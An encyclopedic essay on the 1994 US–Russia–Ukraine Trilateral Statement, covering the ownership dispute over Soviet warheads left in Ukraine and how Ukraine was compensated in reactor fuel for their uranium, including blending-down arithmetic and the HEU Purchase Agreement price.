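# Compensation for warhead uranium under the 1994 US–Russia–Ukraine Trilateral Statement

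## What did Ukraine, Russia and the United States agree in January 1994?

US President Bill Clinton, Russian President Boris Yeltsin and Ukrainian President Leonid Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement, a political declaration with a short annex, in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send Russia every Soviet nuclear warhead left on its territory. Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The United States promised to help pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. The three presidents also anticipated security assurances, which were political pledges to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it, without a legal duty to defend it.

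### The arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, its long-range nuclear forces were spread across four new states: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Ukraine had the third largest nuclear arsenal in the world. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a member of the US negotiating team, gives the most detailed breakdown. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles in silos in its south and west: 46 SS-24s with ten warheads each and 130 older SS-19s with six each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. It also had 44 strategic bombers and their nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In total, it had about 1,900 strategic warheads (warheads for intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers), more than Britain, France and China combined.

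The figure of 1,900 warheads is approximate because bomber weapons were counted in different ways. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, calculated the total under several sets of treaty rules. He counted 1,240 missile warheads each time, but between 274 and 580 bomber weapons, because arms control treaties assigned each aircraft a notional load and their rules for doing so differed. His totals range from 1,514 to 1,820, and a 1996 Pentagon briefing that he cites gives 1,984. A participant in the talks later gave Pifer and others what he said was the precise number, 1,944, made up of 1,272 warheads for missiles and 672 for cruise missiles. Notional loads are adequate for a treaty that limits launchers, but less so for calculating payment for uranium, which only real warheads contain.

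Ukraine had also held tactical warheads, for shorter-range weapons, but these had all gone to Russia by May 1992, some twenty months before the Moscow signing. Their number is much less certain. The White House put it at about 2,500 in a June 1996 fact sheet, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994). Other estimates are higher: about 3,000 from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), 2,650 to 4,200 in *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a country summary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and 2,800 to 4,200 from the broadcaster RFE/RL. Handler found a March 1992 press report that 2,390 were still in Ukraine after 57 per cent had left, which would put the original total at more than 5,500. He also found a 1997 Pentagon statement that counted only about 2,600 in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus together. In 1992 the CIA estimated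 the entire former Soviet stockpile at 30,000, plus or minus 5,000, a margin of error larger than most estimates of Ukraine's tactical stock. The US figure of 2,500 is best read as a low official estimate.

### The treaties behind the Statement

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 strategic warheads. The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties to START I in place of the Soviet Union, and obliged the last three to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty "in the shortest possible time". Under that treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass theirs on.

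Russia's parliament approved START I in late 1992 on condition that the treaty would not take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. START II, a January 1993 treaty with deeper cuts, could not take effect before START I. Ukraine's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore mattered a good deal to Washington, apart from the warheads themselves, but Ukraine had not yet joined in January 1994.

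### Why a warhead has a commercial value

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain one by itself. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235, which takes costly machinery and a great deal of energy. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 per cent U-235, and power reactors like Ukraine's use uranium enriched to roughly 3 to 5 per cent. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 per cent, and weapons material usually contains around 90 per cent.

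Uranium is hard to enrich, but an operator can easily reverse the process by mixing HEU with uranium of low U-235 content. This is called blending down, and it produces LEU. A fuel plant can then turn the LEU into pellets, load the pellets into metal rods and bundle the rods into a fuel assembly for a reactor. The blended uranium can't be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it again. It still retains most of the enrichment work that the Soviet state had paid for decades earlier, and electricity companies pay for that work every time they buy fuel.

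A warhead therefore had a military value, which depended on whether Ukraine could control, maintain and credibly threaten to use it, and a commercial value, which depended only on its uranium and remained after dismantling. By 1994 there was a buyer for such uranium. In February 1993 American and Russian negotiators had concluded the HEU Purchase Agreement, under which Russia would blend down 500 tonnes of weapons HEU and sell the product to the United States as reactor fuel. Ukrainian officials could see that uranium from warheads on their soil might be part of the sale. Some of the warheads also contained plutonium, but Pifer notes that it had no legal commercial value, and nobody in the negotiations proposed to pay for it.

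### Ukraine's energy position

Payment in reactor fuel mattered to Ukraine because nuclear plants supplied about a third of its electricity. The share was 32.8 per cent in 1993 and 34.0 per cent in 1994, up from 25.5 per cent in 1990, and it reached 43.5 per cent in 1996, according to the International Energy Agency data in IndexMundi's *Ukraine*. The Moscow Times' *Energy Crisis Grips Ukraine* puts the nuclear share at 40 per cent "of its energy", which can only mean electricity and even then looks high for the year as a whole.

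Russia supplied all the fuel for those reactors, and Ukraine had been sending its spent fuel back there for reprocessing. When a 1992 Russian law banned imports of radioactive material, Ukrainian plants ran short of storage space. According to NTI, a second Russian law in June 1993 let the shipments resume for reprocessing, but not for storage.

The rest of the energy supply was in worse shape. Ukraine imported almost two-thirds of its energy. Russia provided about 90 per cent of its oil and nearly half its natural gas, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Reassesses Chernobyl*, though other reporting put the gas share at well over half. The Moscow Times article also describes Ukrainian officials defending even the surviving Chernobyl reactors because the fuel bill left them so few alternatives. Russia had been selling at subsidised prices and was moving to world rates. In the autumn of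 1993, Ukraine could afford 2 million of the 8 million tons of cheap oil on offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Little Cash and Less Oil, Ukraine Shivers as Economy Shrinks*. That winter the authorities cut heating by a third, switched off street lights at nine in the evening and rationed television to six hours a day.

Figures for the economy as a whole differ by date and by official, but all show a decline. The Los Angeles Times reported that industrial output had fallen 30 per cent, and a deputy prime minister once told reporters that it had halved in two months. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Beset by Economic Woes*, from early 1994, reports that production fell 33 per cent in the year to January and that inflation was 9,000 per cent in 1993.

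Meanwhile, Ukraine owed Russia money. Pifer puts the debt for natural gas at $1.5 billion to $2 billion, and the press reported the total debt as $2 billion. The total may have been higher than either estimate, because when Yeltsin and Kravchuk met in Crimea in September 1993, they discussed writing off $2.5 billion in energy debts in exchange for ships of the Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine also had leverage. More than 80 per cent of the gas that Russia sold to western and central Europe crossed Ukraine by pipeline, so Moscow had to be careful about cutting off Ukraine's gas.

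Fuel assemblies were almost as useful to Ukraine as cash, because it needed them anyway and would otherwise have had to find hard currency for them or add to what it already owed its Russian supplier. Russia was also short of cash, but it could make the assemblies from material it was about to receive.

### The terms

The Trilateral Statement has a main text, which sets out principles, assurances and the American aid, and an annex, which contains nearly all the quantities and deadlines. The official American record, *Statement by the Presidents of the United States, Russia, and Ukraine* (1994) in the Public Papers of the Presidents, contains only the main text. The copy of the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* at the National Security Archive in Washington includes both. According to Pifer, US officials thought for a while that the annex might have to stay private, before all three governments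 agreed to publish it.

The presidents agreed that it was important to compensate Kazakhstan and Belarus, as well as Ukraine, for what the HEU in the warheads on their soil was worth, and declared that arrangements for "fair and timely compensation" were in place. They described these arrangements only for Ukraine.

Ukraine would transfer warheads and Russia would deliver fuel assemblies at the same time, so neither side had to complete its part first and trust the other to follow. The Statement contains this principle but no schedule beyond the first instalment.

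Russia would begin by providing fuel assemblies containing 100 tons of LEU within ten months, by mid-November 1994. Ukraine would by then transfer at least 200 warheads from its SS-19 and SS-24 missiles, a little over a tenth of the strategic warheads it held. It also promised to remove the warheads from all its SS-24s within the same ten months. Those 46 missiles carried 460 warheads, so Ukraine could meet both commitments and still have several hundred detached warheads in its own bunkers.

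**The remainder.** All other warheads would follow "in the shortest possible time", and Russia would supply the compensating fuel "within the same time period".

The annex allowed Ukrainian representatives to observe the dismantling of the first 200 strategic warheads in Russia. Ukraine already had this right for tactical warheads. Kravchuk had halted their withdrawal in March 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them, and resumed it after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians observe.

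The United States agreed to advance Russia $60 million to help cover the cost of transporting and dismantling warheads and making fuel assemblies. It would deduct this sum from its payments for Russia's future uranium sales under the HEU Purchase Agreement.

Clinton reaffirmed that Ukraine would get at least $175 million for "the safe and secure dismantling of nuclear forces" and the storage of nuclear material. The money would come from the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress had authorised from 1991 to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It was part of nearly $800 million for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the United States promised to seek more. This aid was separate from payment for the uranium.

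Russia and the United States agreed to promote an agreement placing all of Ukraine's nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. According to the annex, the purpose was to allow the "unimpeded export of fuel assemblies" from Russia. Besides being a non-proliferation measure, inspection was therefore a condition for Ukraine to receive the fuel it was due as compensation.

Once START I was in force and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and Russia would reaffirm four security commitments to Ukraine: to respect its independence and existing borders and refrain from force against it; to refrain from economic coercion; to seek immediate UN Security Council action if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons; and not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear power in an attack. Britain was ready to offer the same. Each commitment repeated one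 that the two countries had already made to wider groups of states. The timing put Ukraine at some disadvantage, because warheads were to start moving at once but the assurances would begin only after it joined the treaty, which it did on 5 December 1994.

The Trilateral Statement was not a treaty. Pifer recounts that State Department lawyers preferred the title "statement" to "agreement" because an agreement might have looked legally binding and therefore in need of the Senate's approval. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "assurance" and "guarantee", so before the signing US officials stated for the negotiating record that the word was to be understood in the weaker sense of "assurance". The Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed that they understood it that way.

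### What the presidents left out

The published text gives few commercial details. It has no price for the uranium, in dollars or in fuel, and no total for the fuel that Russia would eventually owe. It also omits the amount of HEU in a warhead, which is needed to calculate that total. The wording does not support a rate of half a ton of LEU per warhead (100 tons divided by 200 warheads), because the 100 tons were to "begin the process" and the 200 warheads were a minimum. The two figures describe a first instalment from each side and need not be equal in value. The working formula, fuel equivalent to the HEU less the cost of conversion and manufacture, came out of earlier talks between Kyiv and Moscow and is not in the document.

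The text has no final date for the warheads either. Its only long deadline, the seven years set by START I, applies to the elimination of all nuclear arms, including missiles, silos and bombers. In December 1991, Ukraine and other former Soviet republics had accepted the end of 1994 as the date for dismantling the weapons, but Kravchuk had since relied on the seven-year deadline instead. He did accept a date for the warheads, 1 June 1996, but gave it in a private letter to the other two presidents.

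The published statement does not mention tactical warheads. Its compensation clause covers HEU in warheads "located on their territories", and by January 1994 Ukraine's tactical warheads had been in Russia for well over a year. Yeltsin's promise to pay for them was also in a private letter, so anyone reading only the published text would conclude that Ukraine had given them up for nothing.

The phrase "on their territories" also allowed the three governments to avoid stating who owned the warheads. The presidents agreed that Ukraine should receive the value of the uranium, but they did not state that Ukraine had ever owned it.

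## Who owned the uranium in the warheads?

Compensating Ukraine for the uranium raised the question of who owned the warheads, which the three governments might otherwise have left alone. If Russia owned them, Ukraine was returning another country's property, and it was unclear why Russia should pay for the uranium. If Ukraine owned them, it had a good claim to the uranium's full value, but it also looked like a nuclear power, and both Russia and the United States insisted that it join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The governments agreed on payment without ever settling who owned the warheads.

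### Ukraine's claim

Ukraine argued that, as a successor state to the Soviet Union, it owned what was on its territory, including the warheads. This was part of a wider dispute over Soviet assets and debts. Russia offered to take on all Soviet foreign debts if it could also keep all Soviet foreign assets, including embassies and gold, and according to Pifer, Ukraine opposed this more strongly than any other former republic. At a difficult meeting between Yeltsin and Kravchuk in the spring of 1992, the Russians claimed ownership of all former Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Ukrainians rejected the claim.

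Russia had already accepted some points that supported Ukraine's claim. The Lisbon Protocol treated Ukraine as a successor to the Soviet Union for the purposes of START I, and Pifer calls it the only legal document in which Moscow recognised that status. After plans for a joint command over the former Soviet strategic forces failed, Russia also treated the missiles, bombers and bases in Ukraine as Ukrainian in practice, which meant it would not have to pay to dismantle them, but it insisted that the warheads were not Ukrainian. Later in the 1990s it bought some of the SS-19s and bombers from Ukraine, usually by writing down Ukrainian debt. This division between missiles and warheads is easier to explain by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts warheads but not the missiles that carry them, than by any rule of inheritance.

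Ukrainian officials first made the claim fairly cautiously. In a December 1992 memorandum, the Foreign Ministry asserted a "right to own all components of nuclear warheads" deployed in Ukraine. A state without nuclear weapons may own enriched uranium, so a claim to the parts and materials did not plainly conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "All components" covered the plutonium as well as the uranium that Ukraine could hope to be paid for.

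Ukraine broadened its claim at the first round of talks with Russia, which opened on 26 January 1993 at a defence ministry sanatorium in Irpin, near Kyiv. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister, headed the Ukrainian delegation. He was also a leader of the nationalist party Rukh and chaired the Rada's working group on START I. On behalf of the government, he read out a statement claiming ownership of the warheads themselves. Russia's chief negotiator, Yuri Dubinin, recalls in his memoir of the talks, *Diplomaticheskii Marafon* (2005), that he noticed the change from "components" to "warheads" at once. Kostenko added that Ukraine had not decided where the warheads would be dismantled, and raised the possibility of a plant in Ukraine, for which Kyiv hoped to get American money. According to Dubinin, the Ukrainians then asked the Russians not to publicise the statement but did not withdraw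 it.

In April 1993, 162 of the Rada's 450 deputies, including Kostenko, signed a declaration calling Ukraine a nuclear state. They argued that START I and the Lisbon Protocol obliged Ukraine to eliminate missiles, bombers and warheads, and that it could not accept such an obligation for things it did not own. This isn't a strong argument, because a state can promise to remove something from its territory whoever owns it. The Foreign Ministry's press office stated that Kostenko's interpretation was not the official position, even though he was leading the government's delegation. On 2 July, the Rada adopted a foreign policy doctrine by 226 votes to 15, declaring that Ukraine had "acquired its own nuclear weapons for historical reasons" and would not use them.

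Later writers disagree about Ukraine's claim. *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*, an article on the idea of nuclear "inheritance", rejects it on the ground that the weapons were in Ukraine "by imposition, not by invitation". That is a fair description, but it does not settle who inherited the weapons, because Moscow had put the missiles and silos in Ukraine in the same way and Russia accepted that those were Ukrainian. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the Soviet nuclear inheritance, is more sympathetic. In a talk on her book, summarised in the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), she described Ukraine as having a legitimate claim to be a successor state while facing heavy American and Russian pressure to disarm.

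### Russia's reply

At Irpin, Dubinin relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that owning nuclear weapons is one of the marks of a nuclear state, so by claiming the warheads Ukraine was claiming to be a nuclear power and going back on what it had signed in Lisbon. He told Kostenko that Ukraine was free to choose its own policy, but that the treaty barred Russia from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging a state without them to get them. Russia could therefore take no part in changing Ukraine's status, he said.

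Russian diplomats also argued that the treaty had no provision for a nuclear state to join, even one that was giving up its weapons. Some Ukrainian leaders made matters worse by asking for such a provision. Defence Minister Kostyantyn Morozov wanted a unique status for a state that temporarily had nuclear weapons, and Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister, proposed that Ukraine "confirm itself temporarily as a nuclear state".

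Many Rada deputies agreed with Moscow that an owner of nuclear weapons could not be a non-nuclear state. The deputies concluded that Ukraine, as the owner, could not join the treaty as a non-nuclear state, while Russia concluded that Ukraine could not be the owner because it had promised to join as one. The premise they shared is open to question, because the duties that Dubinin lists concern the transfer, production and acquisition of weapons and control over them, and none of them mentions legal title. One could argue that a state with title to some warheads, no independent means of using them and a commitment to hand them over was doing nothing that the treaty was meant to prevent.

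Russia had practical reasons to worry, because Ukraine was also taking physical charge of the weapons. According to Dubinin, two units holding more than 600 bomber weapons swore loyalty to Ukraine in May 1992. On 3 July 1993, the day after the Rada adopted its doctrine, the Ukrainian defence ministry ordered that the warhead storage sites become part of its 43rd Rocket Army. The Russian government warned that August of a "dangerous precedent" for other countries close to having nuclear weapons. But Russia's argument concerned ownership of the weapons, and did not show who should receive the money when the uranium inside them was sold as fuel.

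### A right to the value

Pifer writes that US officials tended to agree with Russia about who owned the weapons, but were "less dogmatic" and mostly tried to avoid the question. They firmly believed, however, that Ukraine had ownership rights to the economic value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads.

Ownership normally combines the rights to hold a thing, use it, decide what happens to it and keep the proceeds if it is sold. The law often separates these rights. The beneficiary of a trust, for example, can receive the income from property that someone else holds and manages. In practice, the rights to the warheads were already divided. By the autumn of 1993, American officials had learned that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads, from which the Russians had removed the firing devices. According to both governments, a missile launch needed orders from both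 Moscow and the Ukrainian president. Ukraine held warheads that it could not use alone and had promised to give up. The Americans in effect proposed that Ukraine should have the proceeds, without anyone having to decide whether it had ever held the other rights.

Pifer gives no legal basis for this view, and one is hard to supply. Ukraine might have had a share in the Soviet arsenal because it had been part of the state that built the weapons. But then it would have had a share of all Soviet weapons uranium, including the uranium in Russia, and so would republics that had no warheads. Ukraine might instead have had a right to the uranium's value because the warheads were on its soil. This fits what the governments agreed much better, but Ukraine claimed the whole warhead on the same ground, which does not explain why its right should stop at the uranium's value. Finally, Ukraine might have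 been paid because it held something that Russia and the United States badly wanted. That explains the payment well enough, but bargaining power does not create a right.

The American view still mattered because the United States was buying the uranium. Soon after concluding the HEU Purchase Agreement, US officials told Russian officials that carrying it out would require arrangements to compensate Ukraine fairly for uranium from weapons deployed there. Russia wanted the sale to go ahead, so it had a commercial reason to accept Ukraine's claim to some of the value, whatever it thought of the law.

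The wording of the Trilateral Statement fits the American distinction closely, since the compensation clause covers "the value of the highly-enriched uranium", not the warheads themselves. But the presidents recognised the importance of compensation without declaring that it was owed or that anyone had a right to the uranium's value. The clause also includes Kazakhstan and Belarus, which, according to a summary of Budjeryn's book on the Belfer Center's *Inheriting the Bomb* page, had renounced their claims to Soviet nuclear weapons. Because the clause treats those two countries and Ukraine alike, it cannot depend on Ukraine's claim to own the weapons.

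Each government could therefore read the clause in its own way. Ukraine could take "compensation" to mean what an owner receives for giving up property, while Dubinin called the fuel a "peace dividend", a benefit that Ukraine would get from disarming. These labels had little effect on the accounting in the draft agreements of August 1993. By Dubinin's account, Russia was to cover its costs by selling a share of the uranium from the warheads in Ukraine, and Ukraine would receive the rest of the value as fuel assemblies. A processing firm might offer much the same terms to a customer who owned the material, yet Dubinin insists that Ukrainian ownership of the weapons was out of the question.

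The negotiators also named no owner in the arrangements for looking after the warheads. In the annex to the Statement, Russia undertook to service them and ensure their safety, while Ukraine was to provide the necessary conditions.

### Was it only a claim to payment?

Dubinin left Irpin with two possible explanations for Kostenko's statement. Ukraine might be trying to become a nuclear state, or it might be claiming ownership to get as much as possible for giving up the weapons. He thought practical negotiation would show which was right. If the Ukrainians wanted ownership only to justify payment in fuel, an agreement guaranteeing the fuel would make the dispute "pointless". Russia had already offered the fuel, so he concentrated on working out the details and hoped the claim would fade.

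There is some evidence that Ukraine claimed ownership as a tactic to secure payment. In August 1993 a new Ukrainian delegation under Deputy Prime Minister Valeriy Shmarov took two days to agree on nearly everything, including payment in fuel, without any recognition of Ukrainian ownership. But at Irpin, and again at the second round in March 1993, the Ukrainians had wanted Russia to recognise their ownership in an agreement on keeping the warheads safe, which did not set any payment. Recognition there might have helped Ukraine demand money later, but it is at least as likely that Ukraine wanted recognition for its own sake.

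Dubinin's two explanations leave out this possibility. The magazine Responsible Statecraft (2023), discussing Budjeryn's book, describes a government that was committed to giving up the weapons but stressed its ownership "for reasons of sovereignty and leverage". The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* similarly says Ukraine hoped that asserting ownership as a successor state would bring it international recognition. Ukraine had been independent for barely a year at the time of the Irpin talks, and many Russian politicians did not accept that it should exist. It wanted to be treated as an heir of the Soviet Union, on an equal footing with Russia, whether or not it was also paid, so reactor fuel could satisfy only the financial part of its claim.

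### The accession resolution of November 1994

The Rada claimed ownership again after the compensation had been agreed. It had made the same claim in November 1993, among its conditions for ratifying START I, but dropped those conditions after the Moscow signing. On 16 November 1994 it voted 301 to 8 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kuchma had urged the deputies to join, saying that a complete cycle of warhead production would cost at least $160 billion to $200 billion over ten years. But they attached reservations to the law, one of which, as Dubinin quotes it, declared that Ukraine owned the nuclear weapons left to it by the Soviet Union.

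WISE (1994), the newsletter of an anti-nuclear group in Amsterdam, gave a different account at the time. It described the condition as keeping Ukraine's nuclear materials as its property for peaceful use, "with the exception of its nuclear warheads". That would have been close to the American position and given little reason for a dispute. But Pifer and Dubinin, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both write that the Rada claimed the weapons, and Russia's reaction makes much more sense if they are right. WISE may have been describing a separate passage about the materials that would remain after dismantling.

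The vote is good but not conclusive evidence that the claim was never about money. Russia had agreed in January to pay for the uranium, and fuel deliveries had begun in the spring, so on Dubinin's reasoning the dispute should have been over. The deputies revived it even though this risked the security assurances that Ukraine was about to receive. WISE also reports a condition that would let Ukraine reconsider its membership if it came under economic or military pressure from a nuclear power, which is a security concern. But many warheads were still in Ukraine and much of the fuel was still to come, so declaring ownership might also have protected the remaining payments. US officials sometimes wondered whether the president and the Rada were quietly coordinating, with the Rada playing the "bad cop".

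State Department lawyers were willing to accept the resolution. The United States, Russia and Britain were the three governments that formally received documents of accession to the treaty, and the lawyers thought this role gave the United States some freedom to interpret an ambiguous one. British lawyers agreed, but the Russian Foreign Ministry did not, and on 17 November it publicly asked whether Ukraine was joining as a nuclear or a non-nuclear state. Russian officials suggested a new vote, but the Americans saw no chance that the Rada would take the matter up again. Ukraine also had to hand over the Rada's text as part of its accession, so nobody could leave it out.

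The Americans proposed that Kuchma hand over the resolution with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Russia and Ukraine accepted the idea, but their diplomats and the Americans argued over the wording until the early hours of 5 December, the day of the Budapest ceremony. Kuchma then presented both documents together. The note dealt with Ukraine's status under the treaty, and neither Pifer nor Dubinin says that it withdrew the ownership clause. Russia thus accepted Ukraine as a non-nuclear state even though the papers included its parliament's claim to own nuclear weapons. Dubinin had treated the two as incompatible at Irpin.

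## How was warhead uranium converted into reactor fuel, and was the price fair?

By August 1993, five months before the Moscow signing, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators had agreed on how to calculate the payment, though not on who owned the warheads. Russia would work out how much low-enriched uranium (LEU) could be made from the highly enriched uranium (HEU) in the warheads, subtract its own costs and give Ukraine the rest as reactor fuel. The calculation depends on the amount of HEU in the warheads, the price of LEU and Russia's costs. The price was public, but the amount of HEU was a Russian military secret, and the best source for the costs was the Russian atomic energy ministry, which would do the work. Outsiders can therefore estimate what Ukraine was due but can't confirm it.

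### The formula

Under the formula Pifer gives, Russia owed Ukraine fuel containing LEU equivalent to the HEU in the strategic warheads, less the cost of converting the HEU and producing the fuel. "Equivalent" must mean either the amount of LEU that Russia could make from the HEU or an amount worth as much as the HEU. It cannot mean equal weight, because weapons uranium has about twenty times as much U-235 per kilogram.

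Dubinin describes the fuel due to Ukraine in two ways. In the plan he drew up before the talks, the fuel would match the amount of fissile material that Russia took out of the warheads. In the offer he made at Irpin in January 1993, it would match the value of that material, minus Russia's costs. The difference matters when uranium prices change. If Ukraine is owed a quantity, a fall in the price doesn't change the number of fuel assemblies it is due before costs. But Russia's costs are sums of money, which must be converted into kilograms of uranium before they are subtracted. Under the August 1993 drafts, Russia would recover its costs by selling part of the uranium, so at a lower price it would have to sell more, leaving less for Ukraine.

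The accounts also differ on which costs Russia could subtract. Pifer's description of the August drafts mentions only the cost of turning HEU into LEU, while his fuller statement of the formula adds the cost of making the fuel. Dubinin's offer at Irpin subtracted the cost of disposing of the warheads, which seems to include dismantling them. The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* lists transport, dismantling and fuel production as expenses that the American advance could help Russia meet, but does not divide them between Russia and Ukraine.

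In *Weapons to Fuel*, a study of the HEU Purchase Agreement that he presented in December 1993, Bukharin (1994) writes instead that Ukraine would receive both cash and fuel under the package signed at the Massandra summit between Yeltsin and Kravchuk in Crimea. He dates the summit to the spring, but it took place in September, so his information on the Russian–Ukrainian talks was probably second-hand. Pifer and Dubinin, who both took part in the diplomacy, mention only fuel for the strategic warheads.

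### From warhead to fuel assembly

Bukharin describes the route Russia planned for the uranium it was selling to the United States. Uranium for Ukraine could follow the same route until the last stages.

Trains took the warheads to one of Russia's four dismantling plants, where workers removed the HEU parts. The parts then went to the Ural Electrochemistry Plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, about 30 miles from Yekaterinburg, which had made uranium for Soviet weapons since 1949. Workers there had to turn the metal into a gas, because gases are easy to mix evenly and to purify. They would first oxidise the metal into a powder, then react the powder with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. They would mix this highly enriched hexafluoride with a much larger amount of weakly enriched hexafluoride, called blendstock, and remove chemical impurities in gas centrifuges.

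The product for the United States was uranium hexafluoride containing 4.4 per cent U-235. The plant would condense it into 2.5-ton steel cylinders, test it and ship it, and American companies would make the fuel. For Ukraine, Russia had to make the fuel as well. A fuel factory would turn the hexafluoride back into an oxide, press the oxide into pellets and build the fuel assemblies. Because Ukraine received finished assemblies, the formula subtracted a manufacturing cost that was not part of the American price.

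Russia did not have to use the uranium from Ukraine's warheads in Ukraine's fuel, and it would have struggled to do so quickly. Bukharin estimates that the Ural plant could blend 20 tons of HEU a year, but cites a US government source who put the figure at 10 tons. The United States had ordered the equivalent of 10 tons a year for the first five years. If the lower figure is right, the American order alone would use all of the plant's capacity.

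Russia had ample capacity to make LEU from ordinary uranium instead. The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), and producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.4 per cent takes about six. The 100 tons promised to Ukraine in the first ten months would therefore take about 600,000 SWU. Bukharin puts Russia's total enrichment capacity at some 13 million SWU a year, of which it exported at most 2 million, and he calls the ministry's Siberian plants underemployed. Russia could have made the first instalment with less than 5 per cent of a year's capacity. Payment in kind would then require mainly idle machines and uranium that Russia already had.

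### The blending ratio

The amount of LEU that a given amount of HEU will make depends on three concentrations. Let h be the share of U-235 in the HEU, b the share in the blendstock and p the share in the product. Suppose that a plant mixes H kilograms of HEU with B kilograms of blendstock to make P kilograms of LEU. No uranium disappears in the mixing, so P = H + B. No U-235 disappears either, so hH + bB = pP. Replacing B with P − H and rearranging gives H(h − b) = P(p − b), and therefore:

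LEU per unit of HEU = P/H = (h − b)/(p − b)

Bukharin's figures provide an example. The HEU Purchase Agreement describes the Russian material as at least 90 per cent U-235 on average. The product was to be 4.4 per cent, and the planned blendstock was 1.5 per cent. Each kilogram of HEU would therefore make (90 − 1.5)/(4.4 − 1.5), or about 30.5, kilograms of LEU when mixed with 29.5 kilograms of blendstock. This matches Bukharin's figure of about 305 tons of LEU from 10 tons of HEU.

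The 100 tons of LEU correspond to about 3.3 tons of HEU, or about 16 kilograms for each of the 200 warheads that Ukraine was to send in the same ten months. If the plant blended the HEU with natural uranium instead, each ton of HEU would yield only about 24 tons of LEU, because natural uranium contributes less U-235. The same 100 tons would then correspond to 4.1 tons of HEU, or about 21 kilograms per warhead.

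The result also depends on the enrichment of the fuel, but the annex promises only "low-enriched uranium" without specifying a level. Ukraine's reactors used fuel enriched to roughly 3 to 5 per cent. For comparison, the table also includes 3.6 per cent, which Bukharin uses as the average for American utilities.

| Enrichment of the fuel | Blendstock | LEU per unit of HEU | HEU in 100 tons of LEU | HEU per warhead, if 200 |
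|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 1.5% | 30.5 | 3.3 tons | 16 kg |
| 4.4% | natural | 24.2 | 4.1 tons | 21 kg |
| 3.6% | 1.5% | 42.1 | 2.4 tons | 12 kg |
| 3.6% | natural | 30.9 | 3.2 tons | 16 kg |

These are illustrations, not measurements of Soviet warheads. The annex does not equate the 100 tons with the 200 warheads, and the two governments may simply have chosen round numbers that each could deliver in time.

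The table also leaves out Russia's costs. If Russia kept a quarter of the uranium to cover them and the 100 tons were what remained, the warheads would have contained a third more HEU than the table shows. In the example with 1.5 per cent blendstock, that would be 22 kilograms per warhead instead of 16. A low estimate of HEU per warhead could therefore mean either that Russia deducted a large share or that the warheads contained little HEU.

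These numbers can be roughly checked against a Russian estimate. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky 1995) records that Boris Nikopelov, an official of the Russian atomic ministry, said on a visit to Washington in February 1992 that dismantled warheads would yield 400 to 500 tons of HEU. The CIA estimated that year that the entire former Soviet stockpile was about 30,000 warheads. If Russia had dismantled all of them, Nikopelov's figures would mean an average of 13 to 17 kilograms of HEU each. Russia intended to keep thousands of warheads, so the average for those it dismantled must have been higher. This makes 16 to 21 kilograms believable for Ukraine's strategic warheads, but the check is too rough to choose between the two ends of that range. It also averages over tactical and strategic warheads, which may have differed a good deal.

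### The price in the HEU Purchase Agreement

The American purchase was the only large transaction that could serve as a price reference. The United States and Russia signed the agreement on 18 February 1993. It provided for 10 tons of HEU a year for five years and 30 tons a year for the next fifteen, for a total of 500 tons. On 1 May they agreed on the principles of the first contract, including a price of $780 per kilogram of uranium in hexafluoride enriched to 4.4 per cent.

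The well-known figure of $12 billion follows from these terms. Each ton of HEU makes 30.5 tons of LEU, so 500 tons of HEU make about 15,260 tons of LEU. At $780 a kilogram, that LEU would cost $11.9 billion, or about $23,800 for each kilogram of HEU.

The total assumes a price of $780 for twenty years, but that price applied only to orders placed in fiscal year 1994, and the parties were to review the contract annually. The total also includes the value of the blendstock, and Russia had to pay for conversion and build a second blending plant from the proceeds. Because payments were due through 2013, the whole series would have been worth only about $5 billion at the start, assuming an interest rate of 8 per cent.

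The $780 covered natural uranium and enrichment. An enrichment plant normally needs about 10 kilograms of natural uranium to make a kilogram of uranium at 4.4 per cent. The contract priced natural uranium at $28.50 a kilogram, or $284 in all. The remaining $496 paid for enrichment, at about $82 for each SWU.

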